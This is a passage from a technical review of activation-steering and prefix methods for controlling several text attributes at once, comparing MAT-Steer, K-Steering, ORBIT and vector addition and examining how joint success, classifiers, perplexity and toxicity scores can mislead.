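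Each of these questions tests only one attribute, so no answer had to satisfy all three. A second test rated every response on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. MAT-Steer had the higher average in 55.8% of comparisons with LITO, the strongest earlier steering method, though an average can be higher even when one of the qualities got worse.

Later groups have had mixed results with MAT-Steer. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the set-up, and their unsteered model already scored 89% on the toxicity test. Ghasemi and colleagues trained MAT-Steer on pairs of personality traits, where it raised the average score only from 1.42 to 1.51 out of 10. The gain may have been small partly because those traits are far from the truthfulness and bias that MAT-Steer was designed for.

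### K-Steering: the gradient of one classifier

K-Steering has no vector for each attribute. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one small neural network $g$ to recognise all the attributes from the activations at a layer. During generation they move the activations in the direction that makes the wanted attributes score higher and any unwanted ones lower:

$$a' = a - \alpha \nabla_a \mathcal{L}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\operatorname*{mean}_{k \in T^+} g_k(a) + \operatorname*{mean}_{k \in T^-} g_k(a)$$

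where $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the wanted and unwanted attributes. If $g$ were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the step would amount to adding an average of fixed vectors. Any advantage over CAA's averaged vectors beyond better directions must therefore come from the network's non-linearity, which lets the direction depend on the current activation.

Oozeer and colleagues scored K-Steering with a second classifier, on the final layer. For pairs of conversational tones, K-Steering raised the probability of the wanted tones by 0.21 on OLMo-2-7B, against 0.13 for averaged CAA vectors. On Llama-3.2-3B the gains were 0.17 and 0.12. On Mistral-7B, CAA had the larger gain for pairs, 0.12 against 0.09, although they describe K-Steering as ahead of CAA on every model.

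The scoring classifier has the same design as the one used for steering, so the two may make the same errors. To check the scores, Oozeer and colleagues asked a language model to judge the text in the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences. The model picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of them. With three attributes, it rated the averaged vectors higher in three of the five cases.

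### ORBIT: one rotation for all attributes

ORBIT changes the direction of an activation and, in its basic form, leaves its length alone. It first builds a set of perpendicular directions that together cover all the requested attributes. Let $h_{in}$ be the part of a token's activation $h$ that lies in this shared subspace. ORBIT computes a gate for each attribute, combines the gated vectors into a target direction $t$, and turns $h_{in}$ to face it:

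$$g_k = \max(0, -h \cdot u_k), \qquad t = \frac{\sum_k g_k u_k}{\lVert \sum_k g_k u_k \rVert}, \qquad h' = \lVert h_{in} \rVert\, t + (h - h_{in})$$

A token that already leans towards an attribute has a gate of zero for that attribute. If all of a token's gates are zero, ORBIT leaves the token unchanged.

Rotation doesn't remove the opposition between "concise" and "expert". If a token's activation points away from both equally, the target direction lies halfway between them and has a cosine of only 0.52 with each. If only "concise" needs correcting, the published algorithm turns the whole of $h_{in}$ towards it, which gives $h_{in}$ a component along "expert" of −0.45 times its length. ORBIT acts twice in every Transformer block, so a later step may restore "expert", possibly weakening "concise".

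The table gives part of Ghasemi and colleagues' results. A language model rated each text from 0 to 10 for every requested attribute.

| Model | Attributes | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| | Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| | Two personality traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| | Three personality traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
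| Qwen-2.5-7B | Two tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| | Three tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| | Two personality traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| | Three personality traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 3.18 |

ORBIT's lead is large for personality traits but small for tones. K-Steering had almost no effect, but Ghasemi and colleagues gave its classifier half as many hidden units as Oozeer and colleagues did and trained it for 5 passes over the data instead of 30.

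When steering for "concise" and "expert" together, ORBIT raised the "concise" score from 5.75 to 6.38 and the "expert" score from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging two separate rotations did almost as well, with 6.13 and 7.69. The shared subspace helped much more with empathy and sycophancy, where ORBIT was the only method compared that clearly raised both.

Much of ORBIT's effect on personality traits comes from an optional step that adds a vector after the rotation. In a test on pairs of attributes with Qwen-2.5-7B, CAA at a strength of zero, which should be the same as no steering, scored 2.13. ORBIT scored 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the added vector at its tuned strength, so the addition contributed more than the rotation. With the added vector, ORBIT's text was still far more coherent than CAA's at its own tuned strength (82 against 46 out of 100).

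Ghasemi and colleagues left out the added vector when they tried to make Llama 3 8B's answers helpful, coherent and concise. ORBIT kept helpfulness at 3.47 out of 4, raised coherence from 3.68 to 3.76 and lowered verbosity from 2.71 to 2.50. MAT-Steer made the answers less helpful, less coherent and slightly more verbose. The method in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) learns one subspace shared by all attributes and a separate one for each. It also made the answers less helpful and less coherent, but left verbosity almost unchanged.

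### Does plain addition work?

These remedies were partly a response to an early negative result. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to control five behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. They merged the vectors into one in eight ways, using sums or averages, with or without tuned strengths, and adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness changed substantially in the intended direction. Injecting each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking could then be steered about as well as they could alone, but two others remained unreliable. The fifth, sycophancy, had not responded even when its vector was used alone.

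*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding vectors fails mainly when researchers choose the wrong layers and strengths. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) concludes that every common way of combining vectors loses a good deal of control.

| | Kang and colleagues | Subbiah and colleagues |
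|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Attributes | Output language with conciseness | 36 writing preferences, up to four at once |
| Layers tried | Four, spread through each model | 16 and 20 |
| Main comparison | A written instruction | Each vector used alone |
| Score | Harmonic mean of language, brevity and relevance | Attribute expression and coherence, scored separately |

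Kang and colleagues' results for language and conciseness are not very favorable to addition. They injected the language vector early and the conciseness vector near the middle, at layers 6 and 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the combination generally did worse than telling the model to answer briefly in the chosen language, and it varied more from language to language. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst. They base their positive conclusion mainly on other combinations.

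One reported success also shows how hard it is to score brevity. Asked how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is, the model replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in German, but it does not explain herd immunity.

Subbiah and colleagues scored pairs of writing preferences from 0 to 100. The steering vectors averaged about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama when used alone.

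| Method | Qwen, expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| One vector projected off the other | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

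Projection produced the highest expression on Llama but the lowest coherence on Qwen, so making the vectors perpendicular did not solve the problem. Subbiah and colleagues used the separate-layer method in place of projection or the tuned average when two preferences had different best layers, so the first three rows of the table overlap somewhat.

The tuning procedure may explain much of the incoherence. For each vector, Subbiah and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most expression while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Many vectors were probably already close to that limit, so adding a second one at full strength would push coherence below it. Averaging unit vectors instead weakens the push toward each attribute. If $n$ vectors are perpendicular and the overall strength is $\alpha$, each attribute gets a push of only $\alpha/n$, half as much with four attributes as with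 two. With averaging, expression fell and the texts became more coherent as Subbiah and colleagues added preferences. They suggest raising the strength with each addition, which requires more tuning.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a combination of vectors can lose 20 points compared with single vectors and still beat a written instruction. Kang and colleagues also tested a narrower case, language and length. Both affect a whole response, and Subbiah and colleagues found that preferences of that kind were the easiest to steer even alone, whereas rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues' separate-layer method never placed two vectors more than four layers apart, so it did not fully test Kang and colleagues' proposal. A fairer test would use the same writing preferences but search more layers and tune the vectors' strengths jointly.

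The two groups do differ in how far they generalise. The evidence favors Subbiah and colleagues' caution, because the layer and strength that work for one vector alone don't reliably work for a combination, even when the vectors control language and conciseness.

Kang and colleagues suggest that their weaker results for this pair come from a slight positive cosine between the vectors at late layers. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a cosine of 0.1 would change the push along each vector by only a tenth, and they injected both vectors at earlier layers. Their comparison across languages gives some support for a link between cosine and success, but they call it preliminary.

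### What carries over from prefixes

Steering vectors combine by addition, as LoRA updates do, so a second vector doesn't dilute the first the way a second prefix does. The order of two vectors at the same layer also doesn't matter. The vectors dilute each other only if they are averaged instead of added.

Steering vectors do interfere with each other in later layers, and Ogasawara and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect can be considerable. When they varied the strength of a power-seeking vector, which had a cosine of 0.73 with the wealth-seeking vector, the wealth-seeking score varied by 0.78 on average. When they instead varied a short-sightedness vector, the score still varied by 0.57, although the cosine was only 0.03. Using perpendicular vectors prevents them from cancelling at the layer where they are added, but doesn't prevent interference in later layers.

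Steering vectors make direct conflict easier to detect in advance, because they are fixed and the cosine between two of them takes almost no time to compute. Measuring the remaining interference would need a reference, like the jointly trained modules in Huang and colleagues' definition. This could be a single vector extracted from examples with both attributes. A prompt asking for "concise" and "expert" at once can supply those examples without labelled text.

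## How control is scored and what the scores hide

When Prompt Gating controlled two aspects of restaurant reviews, 84.80% of its texts had the requested sentiment and 75.02% had the requested type of food. Huang and colleagues averaged these scores to get 79.91%. But a user who asks for a negative review of a Mexican restaurant wants both attributes in the same text, and the two scores only give a range for how often that happened. If every text with the wrong sentiment also had the wrong food, 75.02% of the texts had both attributes. If no text failed on both, 59.82% had both attributes, because 15.20% failed on sentiment and another 24.98% failed on food.

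For $n$ aspects with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the limits are

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The range of possible joint success rates widens quickly as aspects are added. With three aspects, Prompt Gating scored 76.93%, 62.73% and 62.24% on the individual aspects, so anywhere from 1.9% to 62.2% of its texts may have satisfied all three.

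Scores for individual requests also help narrow the possible range of joint success. On the request for negative, non-toxic world news, intersection search averaged 75.2% over the three aspects, but the share of outputs with all three could be anywhere from 25.5% to 69.7%.

Where the true joint success rate falls between its lower and upper limits depends on why texts fail. If two modules compete and the model produces one attribute at the expense of the other, the errors fall on different texts and joint success is close to the lower limit. If some texts fail on every attribute, joint success is closer to the upper limit. Joint scores would therefore also provide evidence about what causes attribute degeneration.

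Most of the prefix studies don't report how often a text has all the requested attributes at once. Gu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues give scores for each aspect or an average. Ding and colleagues count a text as correct only if both attributes are right, and Radevski and colleagues require every instruction to be met. The name of a score can also be misleading. Ghasemi and colleagues report a "joint success rate" for ORBIT, but it is the average share of requested attributes that improved over the unsteered text. A method that improved only one of two attributes every time would score 50% without ever improving both.

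### Classifiers against human raters

A relevance score is also only as reliable as its classifier. In Huang and colleagues' two-aspect test, the classifier found the right sentiment in 99.47% of GeDi's texts, the best result of any method. But human raters gave GeDi's sentiment 1.67 out of 5, the worst of the three systems they saw. They gave intersection search 3.71, although the classifier found the right sentiment in only 77.47% of its texts.

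Huang and colleagues suggest that GeDi often produced disfluent sentences with mixed sentiment, which human raters scored lower. A classifier may detect an attribute from a few typical words, even when the sentence makes little sense.

Human ratings have problems too, because raters disagree. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.31 in this study and 0.36 in Gu and colleagues'. Standard kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as just as much of a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, so it may understate how closely the raters agreed. A two-point gap between average ratings is still hard to attribute to noise, but the 0.12-point gap between GeDi and Contrastive Prefix on sentiment in Gu and colleagues' study could easily be noise.

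In that study, the raters and the classifiers ranked the systems similarly on sentiment and topic but not on toxicity. Intersection search had the lowest automatic score of the three systems on toxicity, at 90.7%, but the highest score from the raters, at 4.71 out of 5.

### Perplexity and the GPT-2 models behind it

Perplexity depends on which model computes it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-2 medium and reported a perplexity of 617 for GeDi, while Gu and colleagues used GPT-2 large and reported 117. The generated texts also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the scoring model, but it shows why one shouldn't compare perplexities from different papers.

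Perplexity can rank methods incorrectly on fluency, even within one study. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, GeDi had a much higher perplexity than Contrastive Prefix, but the raters found GeDi's text more fluent. Gu and colleagues call perplexity "relatively unreliable".

### Toxicity scores

Non-toxicity is the easiest of the three aspects to score well on, partly because Gu and colleagues used no openings meant to provoke toxic text. Without the classification loss, their system could hardly write a complete text, but it still scored 96.0% on non-toxicity, the highest in the comparison. That score raised its average from 45.4% on the other two aspects to 62.3% on all three.

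These scores came from Google's Perspective API, which is still running in early December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stay active until December 31. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. One of their main complaints is that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers re-scored a standard set of openings with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed.

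A non-toxicity score from 2022 may therefore not be comparable with one from 2024, even for identical text. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check by scoring the old texts again. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help people study the old classifier but can't be used to score new output.

### Twelve systems under the same conditions

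In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) re-ran 12 systems to remove differences in testing. They used the same four sets of openings and the same three random seeds for every system, and kept each system's original settings. Three classifiers, rather than one, scored each aspect.

The choice of classifier changed how GeDi ranked against PriorControl. GeDi's sentiment score was 97.6% with one classifier, which put it above PriorControl, and 81.0% with another, which put it below. The stricter classifier, from earlier work by Gu and colleagues, labeled 85.7% of real Yelp reviews correctly and missed more than a quarter of the positive ones.

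For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their single-attribute scores with published scores on the same openings. DisCup trains soft prompts using a classifier, while BOLT, CAT-PAW and DExperts adjust the output probabilities.

| System | Aspect | Published | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| PriorControl | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
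| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell, and the correlation between the two columns is only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. But much of the mismatch comes from DExperts, and without it the correlation would be about 0.74. DExperts scored 50.5%, about what we would expect if the requested sentiment had no effect on the text, since any text matches one of the two possible requests. A fault in running the system seems at least as likely as a greatly exaggerated original result.

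The same doubt applies to intersection search in the two-aspect test. The last column below shows the joint success expected if errors on the two aspects were independent.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both right | Sentiment × topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, instruction only | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
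| LLaMA-2 70B, with two examples | 77.5 | 48.7 | 63.1 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 63.7 | 37.9 | 50.8 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Intersection search | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Intersection search scored almost exactly at chance on every measure, but Ding and colleagues got both attributes right 49.8% of the time with it, so its row is probably weak evidence about the method. PPLM's row is too favorable because the version tested could control only science and technology out of the four topics, and systems generally did best there.

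The averages are 21 to 26 points higher than the joint scores but rank the systems in the same order. The product of the two attribute scores is within two points of the joint score in every row. About 64% of Prompt Gating's two-aspect texts would have had both attributes by that rule. The rule is based on one pair of aspects and a handful of systems, and it could fail where attributes clash.

Lorandi and Belz also compared perplexity with SLOR, which corrects for rare words:

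$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $p_M(S)$ is the probability a language model gives the sentence, $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities without context, and $|S|$ is its length. A higher SLOR is better. Perplexity and SLOR gave almost the same ranking of the trained systems, but this did not hold for the instructed chat models. On the two-aspect task, Falcon with instructions alone had a perplexity of 12,328 and PriorControl had 47, but their SLOR values were close, at 11.3 and 11.9. Perplexity may therefore be especially unfair to instructed models.

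### A failure that looks like success

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao define *classifier inversion* as choosing a sentence's code with the classifiers alone. The training measurements stayed healthy to the end and gave no sign that this method would fail. In a synthetic test with four aspects of four values each, at most 0.5% of texts had every attribute right, compared with 0.4% expected from guessing.

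The search is guided by the same classifiers that score its output, so it can exploit their errors without the scores revealing it. Separate classifiers usually exposed the problem, but not always. In one test, the only unseen combination was a negative review of an American restaurant, in the present tense, by a male writer. The benchmark's official classifiers gave LLaMA's output an average accuracy of 64.2%, although the text was garbled and had a perplexity of about 1,181. On garbled text, these classifiers tend to predict "negative", "male" and "present", which happened to match three of the four requested attributes. Over the 39 combinations seen in training, where the same predictions can't always be right, accuracy was 41.3%, about the level of guessing.

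A sentiment test on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 was less clear-cut. One classifier scored the text generated with inverted codes at 50.0% and another at 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to a bias toward "positive", but that classifier also correctly labelled 83% of the texts meant to be negative, so some sentiment may have survived in the broken text.

Distinctness, the share of different word pairs, was higher for the worse text. On GPT-2, it was 0.50 for plain inversion, because random words rarely repeat, and about 0.30 when a penalty kept the codes close to the training data. Perplexity did reveal the failure, dropping from about 132 to around 20 with the penalty. Claude Opus 4.7 also read 20 texts from each method and judged none from plain inversion to be fluent reviews, but all 20 to be fluent when a network predicted the average code instead.

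Bing and Shao deliberately tested inversion without its usual safeguards, such as PPLM's penalty for unlikely text, so their result is more a warning about evaluation than a measurement of methods like PPLM.

### Simply asking for several attributes

Li and Liang developed prefixes partly because GPT-2 couldn't follow written instructions. Because current models can, evaluations of any trained module now need to compare it with a plain written request.

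In Lorandi and Belz's test, LLaMA-2, given only instructions, got both attributes right 48.4% of the time, 5.5 percentage points less than PriorControl. They conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. In Liu and colleagues' three-aspect comparison, a mid-2023 ChatGPT averaged 92.5%, close to the 92.9% for their own trained system. In the three sample stories in *C³TG* (2025), however, the text generated from a written prompt was fluent but drifted from at least one of its attribute targets.

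Lower memory use is a better argument for the trained systems. LLaMA-2 needed about 138 gigabytes of memory and PriorControl needed 6.6, although LLaMA-2 was faster, taking 1.9 seconds per text compared with 3.5 for PriorControl.

Attributes can interfere with one another even without modules. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models for texts at five levels of an attribute, such as humor. GPT-4.1 then ranked the texts by how strongly they showed it. The table gives the correlation between the requested and judged orders for stories, where 1 means a perfect match. The first number is for prompts that set only that attribute, and the second is for prompts that also set a level for the attribute paired with it.

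| Attribute (partner) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness (humor) | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

The prompt requested the same level of the partner attribute throughout each ranking, so changes in that request can't explain the drops. There were no prefixes or merged weights, so competition between them can't explain the drops either. Part of the attribute degeneration seen with modules may therefore come from the attributes or the model itself. The drops also vary widely between models of similar size, and Qwen3's were small except on clarity.

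Tests of larger models mostly use requirements other than sentiment and topic. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models conversations with one to three format requirements, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Even individual requirements were hard, as the models met only 37.5% of them.

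Most models met three requirements at once about a third as often as they met one. That is better than expected if the requirements were independent, in which case a model that meets one 41% of the time would meet all three 7% of the time, or about a sixth as often. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which would remove many sets of conflicting requirements.

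A second part of the benchmark is closer to attribute control because it covers qualities like tone and intended audience. A language model judges the responses in this part, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking.

Stronger models seem to lose less as requirements accumulate. In *LIFT* (2026), each step up in requirement density lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.5% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%, while Kimi K3 lost almost nothing. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop for nearly all models only above 15 requirements, far more than the two to four aspects in the prefix experiments. It also found that, in plain prompts, Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed the first items in a list most reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones.

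None of these studies tests a 2026 model on the sentiment and topic requests used to test prefixes. A direct comparison would need to use the same openings, classifiers and human raters for both approaches, and count the texts that meet the whole request.
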